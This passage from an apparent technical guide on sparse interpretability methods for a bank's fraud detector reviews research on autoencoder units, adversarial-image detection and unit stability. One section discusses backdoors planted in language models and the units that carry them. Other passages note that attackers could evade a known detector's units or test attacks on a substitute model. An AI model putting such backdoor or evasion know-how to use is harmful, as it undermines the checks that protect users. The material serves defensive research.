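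A fraud analyst could make the same mistake with December payments, when many large purchases are gifts. The unit's top cases might all come from electronics shops, even though it has no input for shop type. Annotators may also notice the subject of the examples and miss their structure. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), they often labelled units in a language model by topic, such as politics, when the units responded to grammar, such as plural nouns. Labelling a fraud unit "stolen-card shopping spree" would be a similar error, because the label describes a story about the payments instead of the unit's inputs.

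A unit may stay inactive on other inputs that fit its name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activated each unit of a sparse autoencoder. Of 1,347 units that had scored well on interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the unit indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures.

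With two inputs, the bank can check all this by plotting the unit's activation on one chart for every combination of amount and gap, including those that no customer has yet produced. This is the strongest practical argument for a low interpretability threshold, since the same chart for six inputs, with 20 values of each, would need 64 million points.

### Correlated and opaque inputs

A correct description of a unit may still mislead readers about what attackers exploit. Suppose the time since the last purchase and a reversed count of the week's purchases have a correlation of 0.9. A unit that gives only the first input a weight of 2 and a unit that gives each input a weight of 1 would have totals with a correlation of about 0.97. Ordinary payments provide little basis for learning one unit over the other, so another training run might produce a unit with a different name.

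A thief can separate the two inputs, for example by making several tiny purchases and then waiting. To learn which input matters, the bank can find or generate payments that follow a long gap or few recent purchases, but not both, and check which ones the decision model scores too low. If there are too few such payments to tell, the analyst can include both possibilities in the name, as in "large amount after a long gap, or after few recent purchases". The factor groups already list likely substitutes.

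Correlated inputs cause a different error when one unit uses both with opposite signs. A unit with weights of 2 on this week's spending and −2 on average weekly spending responds to the difference between them, although it seems to detect "high spending this week and low average spending". It can be very active for a customer who always spends heavily and has just spent even more, so "spending has risen" is a better name. The factor-group rule would probably prevent such a pair, but the L1 penalty doesn't.

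Counting a unit's inputs also doesn't show whether they make sense. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) lists features that users can't read, including codes such as "x12", unfamiliar abbreviations and the outputs of principal component analysis, which blends many columns into a few new ones. A unit with two such blends of 50 columns each would meet FICO's threshold but depend on up to 100 columns. Even an input that an analyst can read, such as the ratio of two decaying averages, may not describe anything they can reason about. The bank could require a plain-English definition of every input before training the detector, and exclude any input that nobody can define.

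### Whether readable units help people

Wong and colleagues also tested whether sparse layers help people predict a model's behaviour. They showed online workers pictures of five units that an image classifier used to recognize some object, along with the weights, but didn't name the object. The workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would score highest for that object. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

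The number of inputs also affects how well people can predict a model's output, according to Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In their experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than people using the eight-input model with hidden weights.

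The result for unusual cases is more worrying for a fraud team. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People also corrected such errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. A bank could similarly highlight extreme inputs and have analysts judge a payment before they see the detector's reasons.

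Predicting a model's behavior is also different from judging its quality. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models.

None of these experiments used fraud analysts, but *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports interviews with analysts who had reviewed transactions using explanations of a model's scores. They commonly asked for reasons they could check against other parts of the data. A reason such as "$420, against an average of $60" meets that request better than "high-risk spending pattern".

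A bank can test the names it gives units by showing analysts a unit's description and some new payments, and asking them to predict which payments will activate it. It can then change one input and ask again. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified a need for better checks of this kind after watching five doctoral students explore units in a news classifier. Some of the students couldn't reproduce a unit's behaviour with their own test cases, partly because the short snippets they saw left out words that affected the unit.

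Having a language model take the test would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make predictions without using the explanation they receive. For example, a model might guess that a $5,000 payment activates a fraud unit whatever description it is given. Swapping descriptions between units would reveal this, because the predictions should become much worse if the model was using the descriptions.

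## Finding attack-related units in large models

Limiting each hidden unit to two inputs works for payments because each input means something on its own, but a pixel is only the brightness of one dot. An image classifier for 224 by 224 colour photographs has 150,528 inputs. A hidden unit connected to two of them could compare two dots but couldn't detect an edge, let alone a face. Moving the camera slightly would also shift the face onto different pixels.

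Words pose a similar problem because their meaning can depend on other words anywhere in the text. "Bank", for example, may mean a lender or the side of a river. A language model also converts each word into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers before its first hidden layer, none of which has a name. A unit with two of these numbers as inputs would satisfy FICO's interpretability threshold, even though nobody could say what it detected.

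Researchers have therefore moved the sparsity further into the network. Some limit the connections between a model's internal units. Others leave the model unchanged and train a second network to represent its activations using only a few units at a time.

### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, limits the number of connections between units in transformers. After every training step, the training code sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 is non-zero in the sparsest models. This L0 limit applies to each matrix as a whole, so some units can still have more connections than others.

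The researchers tested their models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They found the circuits by fixing as many nodes as they could at their average activations while keeping the errors below a set level. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Each step depends on only a few earlier ones, so a person can follow the whole process.

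Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that unmatched brackets in a comment before the list would make the average too high, and that a very long list would make it too low. Both inputs fooled the model, and the long list also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is close to what FICO wants from its detector, since the researchers found the weakness by examining the network instead of collecting attacks. But they spent roughly a day on each circuit and had picked tasks that looked simple.

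Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers don't expect the most capable models to ever be weight-sparse, and they haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

As a partial solution, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation-mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. This suggests that a sparse model can help explain a dense one, though they tried it on only a couple of simple behaviours.

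Most non-zero weights in a sparse model still have no simple explanation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* used a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters. The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied and, as a check, switched it off only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect, apply to no more than half the text, and keep working on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, about 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that passed, and in another sparse model 10% did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

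### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works on a model that somebody has already trained. It takes the model's activations at one point, a list of numbers h, and passes them through an encoder and a decoder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, give the standard form:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz

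The encoder, E, turns h into a longer list z, which holds the activations of the autoencoder's own units. The decoder, D, gives each unit a direction and rebuilds h by adding up the directions in proportion to the activations. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty like the one FICO uses, but it applies to activations instead of weights.

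Suppose h is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h exactly by activating the first two units at 3 and 4, or only the third at 5. The L1 penalty favours the single unit, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. If h represents a picture of a dog, the autoencoder now encodes it with one "dog" unit instead of a mixture of two others.

The penalty also makes activations too small. With λ at 1, lowering the third unit's activation from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by 0.5. A top-k autoencoder avoids this by removing the penalty and instead keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. In the example, the dot products of h with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5, so k = 1 keeps only the third unit, at its full value. A drawback of this method is that it uses the same number of units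 for simple and complicated inputs.

The L1 version has the same rescaling loophole as FICO's penalty. If the third direction could grow to (6, 8), an activation of 0.5 would rebuild h with a tenth of the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

A sparse autoencoder therefore has activity sparsity but not connection sparsity. Each unit takes all of h as input, and h may depend on every pixel or word, so an analyst can't tell from the weights what the unit detects. Analysts usually name a unit based on the cases that activate it most, which carries the risks described earlier. A second training run may also produce different units.

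### Detecting altered images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses these units to detect attacks on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the model describes a different picture. The detector, SAEgis, selects units by comparing their activity on attacked and ordinary cases, much as FICO's semi-supervised model does.

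The researchers trained autoencoders at nine points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, using 500,000 samples of ordinary data. Each autoencoder had 32,768 units, of which at most 64 could be active on any one patch of an image. The researchers then ran clean and attacked images through the model and scored each unit on each image:

score = highest activation on any patch × log(1 + number of patches where the unit is active)

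The logarithm prevents widespread activity from dominating the score, so a strong response to one small area can still count. If a unit has the same peak activation on two images but is active on one patch in the first and 100 patches in the second, its score is only about 6.7 times as high on the second.

Next, the researchers averaged each unit's scores over the attacked images and subtracted its average over the clean ones. They kept the 256 units with the largest differences. FICO's contrast strength divides the averages instead. In the earlier example, this made unit D score far higher than unit A, although D had fired on only two tagged payments. With subtraction, A scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and D scores 0.009. But subtraction favours units whose activations are high on all images. A unit that averaged 10.5 on attacked images and 10 on clean ones would score 0.5 and outrank A, even if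 the difference was mostly noise.

To test a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 units are active on each patch and averages the counts. It flags the image if this average exceeds a threshold that only 2% of clean images exceed. Setting the threshold requires no attacked images, which is useful because nobody knows what future attacks will look like. However, the researchers set it using 100 clean images, so its exact value depended on the two or three with the highest averages.

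They used three sets of images. NIPS17 and LLaVA contain everyday pictures, and the third set contains medical images. For each set, they used 800 clean and 100 attacked images to choose units, then tested on 100 of each. The attacks were SSA-CWA, which is older, and two stronger recent ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack.

The table below compares SAEgis with two other detectors. One averages the model's ordinary activations separately over clean and attacked images, then checks which average a new image's activations are closer to. The other, PIP, trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns when it answers an irrelevant question. "Caught" is the percentage of attacked images that the detector flagged, and "correct" is the percentage of flagged images that were attacked. The last column shows the change in the percentage caught when the detector was trained on only the older attack and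 tested on a newer one.

| Detector | Same image set: caught | Same image set: correct | Different image set: caught | Different image set: correct | Unseen attack: change in caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations, one layer | 88.4 | 98.3 | 92.5 | 67.8 | −43.3 |
| Ordinary activations, three layers | 98.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 71.4 | −1.5 |
| PIP | 92.4 | 97.8 | 70.4 | 96.8 | −7.5 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 89.9 | 98.1 | 85.3 | 93.3 | −46.6 |
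| SAEgis, three layers | 97.0 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 93.1 | −1.0 |

The sparse units had no advantage over ordinary activations when the training and test images came from the same set, but they helped when the test images came from a different one. After training on medical images, the three-layer detector with ordinary activations flagged every image altered by M-Attack, but also nearly every clean LLaVA image. SAEgis caught 99% of those attacks, and 91% of its flags were correct. The researchers suggest that ordinary activations carry more detail, which helps when the test images resemble the training images but encourages overfitting.

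How well SAEgis detected an unseen attack depended heavily on which layer it read. The one-layer version reads the activations passed from the model's vision part to its language part. With units chosen on SSA-CWA, it caught only 35% of the NIPS17 images altered by M-Attack, compared with 95% when it had seen M-Attack. SAEgis caught 91% at the first vision layer and 99% with three layers combined. The researchers think different attacks leave similar traces in fine textures, which early layers detect, but change the overall meaning of the image in different ways.

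These tests cover a narrow range of attacks. M-Attack and FOA-Attack are so similar that they activate almost the same units, so testing both adds little to testing one. All three attacks also aim to fool the model, not the detector. An attacker who knew the 256 units could try to alter an image without activating many of them.

SAEgis also failed when clean images from a new source produced different activations in the model. With units and a threshold from LLaVA, too many clean medical images activated attack-related units, and only 69% of the flags for SSA-CWA were correct. For M-Attack, the counts of active attack-related units shifted downwards instead, and the detector missed 34% of the attacks. Resetting the threshold with clean images from the new source could fix both problems. It wouldn't have helped with the unseen attack on NIPS17, where the counts for clean and attacked images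 overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

Half the test images were attacks, so the flags look more reliable than they would be in normal use. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 97% of attacks and flagged 2% of clean images would raise about 21 false alarms for every attack it caught.

For FICO's purposes, the number of units matters as much as the detection rate. SAEgis needed at least 128 units to catch attacks consistently, so the signal was spread across many of them. The count doesn't depend on what any unit means. The result supports choosing sparse units by comparing their average activity, and it shows that this can work with few examples. Ten attacked images and 800 clean ones gave a score of about 80%, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct. The result doesn't show that an analyst could read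 the chosen units and understand the attack.

The researchers also tried using the autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect attacks, but the error was almost the same for clean and attacked images. The autoencoder used different units to reconstruct the attacked images.

### Backdoors and unfamiliar inputs

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for the units behind backdoors in language models. They ran the same prompts, each containing a trigger, through a clean model and a copy with a backdoor, then ranked the autoencoder's units by how much their average activation differed between the two models. Because the prompts were identical, the differences had to come from the backdoor, not the subject of the text.

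A bank usually has no clean copy of its decision model to compare with, but it could use matched pairs of payments. If it creates attacks by altering real payments, it can subtract each original payment's activations from those of the altered version. A unit that responds to large payments in general would then score highly only if the alterations made it more active.

In Qwen3-8B, five units were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. To test whether these units mattered, the researchers strengthened or suppressed them by pushing the model's activations along or against a unit's direction. They tried this on a backdoor they hadn't used to find the units, which made the model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. Suppressing one unit cut the backdoor's success rate by 96%, and strengthening another produced the same misbehaviour on 89% of ordinary prompts. The effects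 were weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly. Suppressing any of the five units had no effect on a backdoor that locks the model behind a password.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on the units for one backdoor and used it to detect triggers for others. Across six models it scored between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The best single unit for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but picking the best of several after seeing their scores inflates the result. The classifier's scores are too low for automatic blocking, though they suggest that attacks with different triggers can share units.

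If a bank has no examples of attacks, it can look for cases that don't resemble ordinary ones. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) did this for images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For each class, such as "golden retriever", they averaged the autoencoder's activations over the training images. For a new image, the image classifier predicts a class, and the detector compares the image's activations with that class's average using cosine similarity, which measures how similar the two patterns are and ignores their overall size. An attack that made every unit 10% more active would leave the similarity unchanged, so this measure avoids one of the problems with contrast strength.

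The detector averages the similarities over several layers and flags an image if the average is low. On a vision transformer, it scored an average of 0.924 at separating familiar images from eight sets of unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, its lead was only 0.896 to 0.893. Its lowest scores were on SSB-Hard, with 0.726 on the vision transformer and 0.643 on ResNet-50, where another method reached 0.725.

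The best layer depended on the kind of change. Early layers were better at detecting blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, while the final layer was best for some sets with unfamiliar subjects. As with SAEgis, combining layers was safer than relying on one.

None of the unfamiliar images were attacks. A similar detector for payments would flag a customer's first boat purchase and could miss a thief whose payments looked ordinary. It would be more useful for finding regions with little data where the bank should test its decision model than for deciding which payments to block.

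### Superposition and adversarial examples

These detectors work on attacks people have already devised, but they don't explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a model. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

In two dimensions, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. A model that stores three features in two dimensions has to let their directions overlap, so activating one feature also changes the readings of the others. With thousands of dimensions, a model can store far more features than dimensions while keeping each overlap small.

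Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how an attacker could exploit overlap between features. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the target, but raising all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5. The change looks like noise because it consists of many small changes unrelated to the target. Ordinary inputs rarely contain so many of these features at once.

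To test the idea, researchers trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature appeared, from every input to one input in ten. Networks trained on rarer features stored more features per dimension, and attacks increased these networks' reconstruction errors more. The correlation between features per dimension and this vulnerability was about 0.99.

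That figure is less decisive than it looks, partly because it comes from a repeat of an earlier experiment, whose attacks each target one output. With the main attack, which aims to increase total error, vulnerability generally rose but dropped sharply at the point where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. The rarity of the features also drove both measurements, so any other property that changed steadily with rarity would also correlate highly with vulnerability.

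Gorton and Lewis partly address this by training the networks on attacks while keeping the features just as rare as before. The networks became less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. Many were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the features overlap seems to matter as well as how much they overlap.

Nobody has a list of the true features of ResNet18, a real image classifier, so the researchers measured superposition indirectly. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for versions of the network trained to resist attacks than for the ordinary version. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition. But training on attacks could also make a network discard fine detail, which might make its activations easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap.

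They then counted how many autoencoder units were active on clean and attacked images. On 15 September 2025, they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences. The table gives the average number of active units over 100,000 images of each kind, with the ratio to clean images in brackets.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 (1.28) | 40 (1.12) |
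| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 (1.29) | 42 (1.28) |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 (1.10) | 76 (1.23) |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 (1.03) | 101 (1.39) |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 (1.02) | 351 (2.79) |

The jump to 351 units under the multi-step attack fits the theory, since that attack has more chances to combine many small overlaps. But the one-step attack barely changed the number in the last stage. Unfamiliar images might also activate more units for reasons unrelated to superposition. Comparing attacked images with images that contain the same amount of random noise would help settle this.

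Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a simpler network in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input was evidence for one class, and the network had to pick the class with the most evidence after squeezing everything through a narrow layer. To make it choose class k instead of class j, an attacker should change the inputs in proportion to

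Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here E holds the weights into the narrow layer, and wₖ and wⱼ are the readout directions for the two classes. Changing the evidence for a third class helps the attacker when the directions overlap, by an amount the formula gives, but would not help if all the directions were at right angles.

Attacks found by a standard algorithm closely matched the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where random changes would score about 0. The attacks also changed inputs unrelated to either class, by amounts that depended on the overlaps, which is better evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability. The match alone doesn't show this, because the best attack on a linear network such as this one always follows from the weights, even without overlap.

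Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time when their features were arranged differently, but 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same. If this holds more widely, a thief who trains a substitute for a bank's model on its past approvals and refusals might end up with a similar arrangement of features, and could then test attacks on the substitute without sending any payments.

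Neither study shows that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis say it might be, but they acknowledge that they can't control superposition in a real model and measure what happens. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. A rival theory is that adversarial examples arise because models learn patterns in the data that do predict the answer but are easy for an attacker to change.

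No one has proven that superposition exists in large models. Barez and colleagues point out that a unit can respond to several unrelated things even when a network has enough units for all its features. Autoencoders can also find readable features in a network without superposition, so their success doesn't prove that the features overlap.

The amount-and-gap attack can work without superposition, because it exploits a relationship the decision model may have learned correctly. Superposition could explain stranger weaknesses, such as a score that falls because of a combination of shop type, hour and currency with no sensible connection to fraud.

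### Sparse data and sparse activity

"Sparsity" means different things in the superposition experiments, where it makes networks vulnerable, and in the autoencoder, where it helps researchers find attacks. In the experiments, sparse features are those that appear in few cases in the data. They encourage superposition because a network can store them in overlapping directions and rarely make a mistake. Two features that each appear independently in 1% of cases occur together only once in 10,000 cases. If each appears in half the cases, they occur together a quarter of the time, and overlap causes mistakes much more often.

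A sparse autoencoder keeps most of its own hidden units inactive on any given input, to separate features that another model has stored together. It doesn't change that model. A bank that attached one to its decision model might understand the model better, but a thief could still exploit the overlaps between features.

Weight-sparse training changes the model and discourages units from sharing features, but it doesn't remove every weakness. A few stray brackets in a comment fooled the bracket-counting model, which was weight-sparse.

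## Testing whether the units are reliable

A hidden unit can be an accident of one training run even if it survives pruning and gets a sensible name. Before relying on a unit, a bank should test whether it reappears when the bank retrains the detector, whether its name predicts its activation on new payments, whether the models depend on the pattern it represents, and whether it responds to attacks made by a method not used in training. The bank should report the results separately because a unit can pass some tests and fail others.

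### Retraining the detector

Training starts from random weights, and the training payments are only a sample of what customers and thieves do. Both affect which units a detector ends up with. A bank can test for both by retraining 20 times:

1. Set aside 10,000 payments, some tagged 1 and some tagged 0, and keep them out of every run.
2. For each run, pick a new random seed and a random half of the remaining cards, then train and prune a detector in the usual way.
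3. Put the reserved payments through every detector and record the activations.
4. Compare each unit in the bank's main detector with the units in each new one. Two units match if they have the same inputs and their activations have a correlation of at least 0.9.
5. Report how many of the 20 runs contain a match for each unit.

Matching units requires comparing both their inputs and their activations. A unit for large amounts after long gaps has the same inputs as a unit for large amounts after short gaps, but their activations differ. Two units with different inputs can also have nearly identical activations on ordinary payments but different activations during an attack.

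The bank should also count matches more loosely, accepting any input from the same factor group. The results might look like this:

| Unit in the main detector | Runs with the same inputs | Runs with inputs from the same factor groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and time since last purchase | 9 | 19 |
| Amount and unfamiliar shop | 18 | 18 |
| Hour and currency | 2 | 3 |

Here the amount-and-gap pattern is reliable, but the measure of the gap is not, so the unit's name should mention the alternatives. The hour-and-currency unit probably arose by chance. It could also reflect a real attack with so few examples that half the cards rarely include enough of them, so the bank should look at the payments behind the unit before deleting it.

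Counts from 20 runs are rough. A unit that recurs in 18 of them has an estimated recurrence rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. The looser count, which matches groups rather than exact inputs, also produces more matches by chance. Suppose 100 inputs fall into 20 groups of five, and each detector keeps 40 two-input units. If training picked the units at random, a given pair of inputs would appear in fewer than 1% of runs, but a given pair of groups would appear in about 19%, or nearly four runs in 20. Three matches for hour and currency are therefore not evidence of a reliable unit, since chance alone would produce about as many.

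Shuffling the tags and repeating the whole procedure gives a better baseline. If a unit recurs just as often with shuffled tags, its stability comes from the inputs or the training method. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies a similar rule to autoencoders by comparing each stability score with the score random units would get.

### Why the lasso swaps correlated inputs

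The amount-and-gap unit uses different inputs in different runs because the L1 (lasso) penalty tends to keep only one of several similar inputs. Suppose two measures of the gap, A and B, have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and, in one sample, correlations of 0.52 and 0.50 with the tag. In a linear model with standardized variables and a penalty of 0.2, A gets a weight of 0.52 − 0.2 = 0.32. B's correlation with the remaining error is then 0.50 − 0.95 × 0.32 = 0.196, which is just below the penalty, so B's weight stays at zero.

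If another sample reverses the two correlations, B gets the weight of 0.32 and A gets a weight of zero. A difference of 0.02 is about what chance would produce in a sample of 200 payments. An L2 penalty would divide the weight almost equally between A and B, which is more stable but leaves the unit with more inputs.

In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) proved a version of this for large samples. When two inputs are equally good stand-ins for the same unobserved cause, the lasso typically selects only one of them, and it is equally likely to select either.

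Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced the standard way to measure such instability. The method draws many random halves of the data, runs the lasso (or any other selection method) on each half, and records the share of halves in which it selects each variable. It keeps the variables whose share reaches a cut-off, π, at one or more of the penalties tried. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections, E(V), has a limit:

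E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of candidates and q is the average number selected from each half, counting everything selected at any of the penalties. If the candidates are the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, each run selects 50 and the cut-off is 0.9, the limit is 2,500 / (0.8 × 4,950), or about 0.6 false pairs. The proof assumes the selection method treats all irrelevant candidates alike. This is doubtful for payment data, because some irrelevant inputs resemble useful ones much more than others do. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses both halves of each split and obtains a tighter limit under mild extra conditions.

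Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of bacteria, each with measurements of 4,088 genes. They scrambled the data for all but six genes, so only those six could have a real relationship with the outcome. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen for the best predictions, included 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unscrambled genes stood out clearly from the scrambled ones. All six stood out when they also varied the penalty on each gene at random.

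Stability selection can miss useful inputs that are correlated, because the lasso divides its choices among them. If ten measures of the gap are equally good, the lasso may choose each in only 10% of the halves, and none will reach the cut-off. Faletto and Bien simulated this with ten close stand-ins for a strong cause, ten weaker causes and 80 irrelevant inputs. Many of the weaker causes ranked above the stand-ins, although any one stand-in would have predicted the outcome better.

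They solve this by counting how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster. A bank's factor groups are already suitable clusters, which is why the table above uses the looser count. When the groups are unknown, *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) compares the spaces that the selected inputs span, so swapping one input for a close substitute barely lowers the score.

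### How often autoencoder units come back

The best evidence on retraining comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers have trained many times on the same language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired each of the 32,768 units in one autoencoder with a unit in the other. They counted a pair as shared if it was the best match for both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

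Only 42% of the units were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the units in any one of them had no match in the other eight. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Adding more units or allowing more of them to be active at once reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

These results surprised some researchers because a 2024 paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had found training robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier autoencoders were smaller and used an L1 penalty, which also gave more overlap in their own tests.

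*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) followed individual units through 96 training runs on GPT-2, another small language model. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The units fell into two distinct groups, a larger one that reappeared nearly every time and a smaller one that almost never did. The table compares types of autoencoder with 16,384 units each.

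| Type | Average number of active units | Variation explained | Units in at least 95% of other runs | Units in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned threshold for each unit | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 autoencoder was the most stable but reconstructed the model's activations least accurately. More training reduced the share of unstable units in the top-k version until it levelled off at about 8%.

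Many unstable units seem to be the autoencoder's equivalent of swapped inputs. Their directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but different sets of directions can describe the same plane, so individual units within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

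Unstable units were also active less than half as often as stable ones. This is a problem for a bank because a new attack is rare by definition, so its unit may reappear less reliably than units for common patterns.

Even if every seed produced the same units, those units wouldn't be unique, because changing the number of units changes what they represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units, and two on Google's Gemma 2. They moved units from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some units reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others mostly duplicated information it already had and could replace its existing units.

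Larger autoencoders also merged ideas that smaller ones kept apart. For example, an autoencoder with six units can use one for each of three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two units. With nine units, it can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement even though "blue square" is not a basic idea. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 units and found that a unit for Albert Einstein broke down into several units, including ones for science, famous people and Germany.

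In a fraud detector, one unit could likewise represent large payments after long gaps, or separate units could represent the amount and the gap. The bank should therefore vary the number of hidden units as well as the seed and the cards. If the pattern appears with only one number of units, the bank can still use the unit, but it shouldn't assume that its units cover all of the detector's weaknesses.

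Good performance doesn't guarantee stable units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token version, but only 2% of the units matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% of the units matched. A bank that checks only how well its detector predicts the tags could likewise stop collecting data long before the units become stable.

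### Improving consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic. They propose that every autoencoder study report a consistency score, which is the average cosine similarity, ignoring signs, between paired units from two runs. Top-k autoencoders scored about 0.80 on a language model, but the share of units that recurred may be different. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7.

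The two sides also disagree about which type of autoencoder is more consistent. On artificial data, Song and colleagues found that top-k units had a similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for an L1 version, but they had given the autoencoder the right number of units and the right k. Nobody knows either number for real language models, where the L1 versions were more stable in tests by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Consistency can also depend heavily on k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), 64% of units had matches in both of two other runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256.

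Lim and colleagues also checked whether matching units do the same thing. The activations of units with similar directions had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-best candidates. This supports using activations to match units in a fraud detector. They could also use a single run to predict which units would recur, with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Such predictions are useful when an autoencoder takes days to train, but a bank's detector is small enough to retrain instead.

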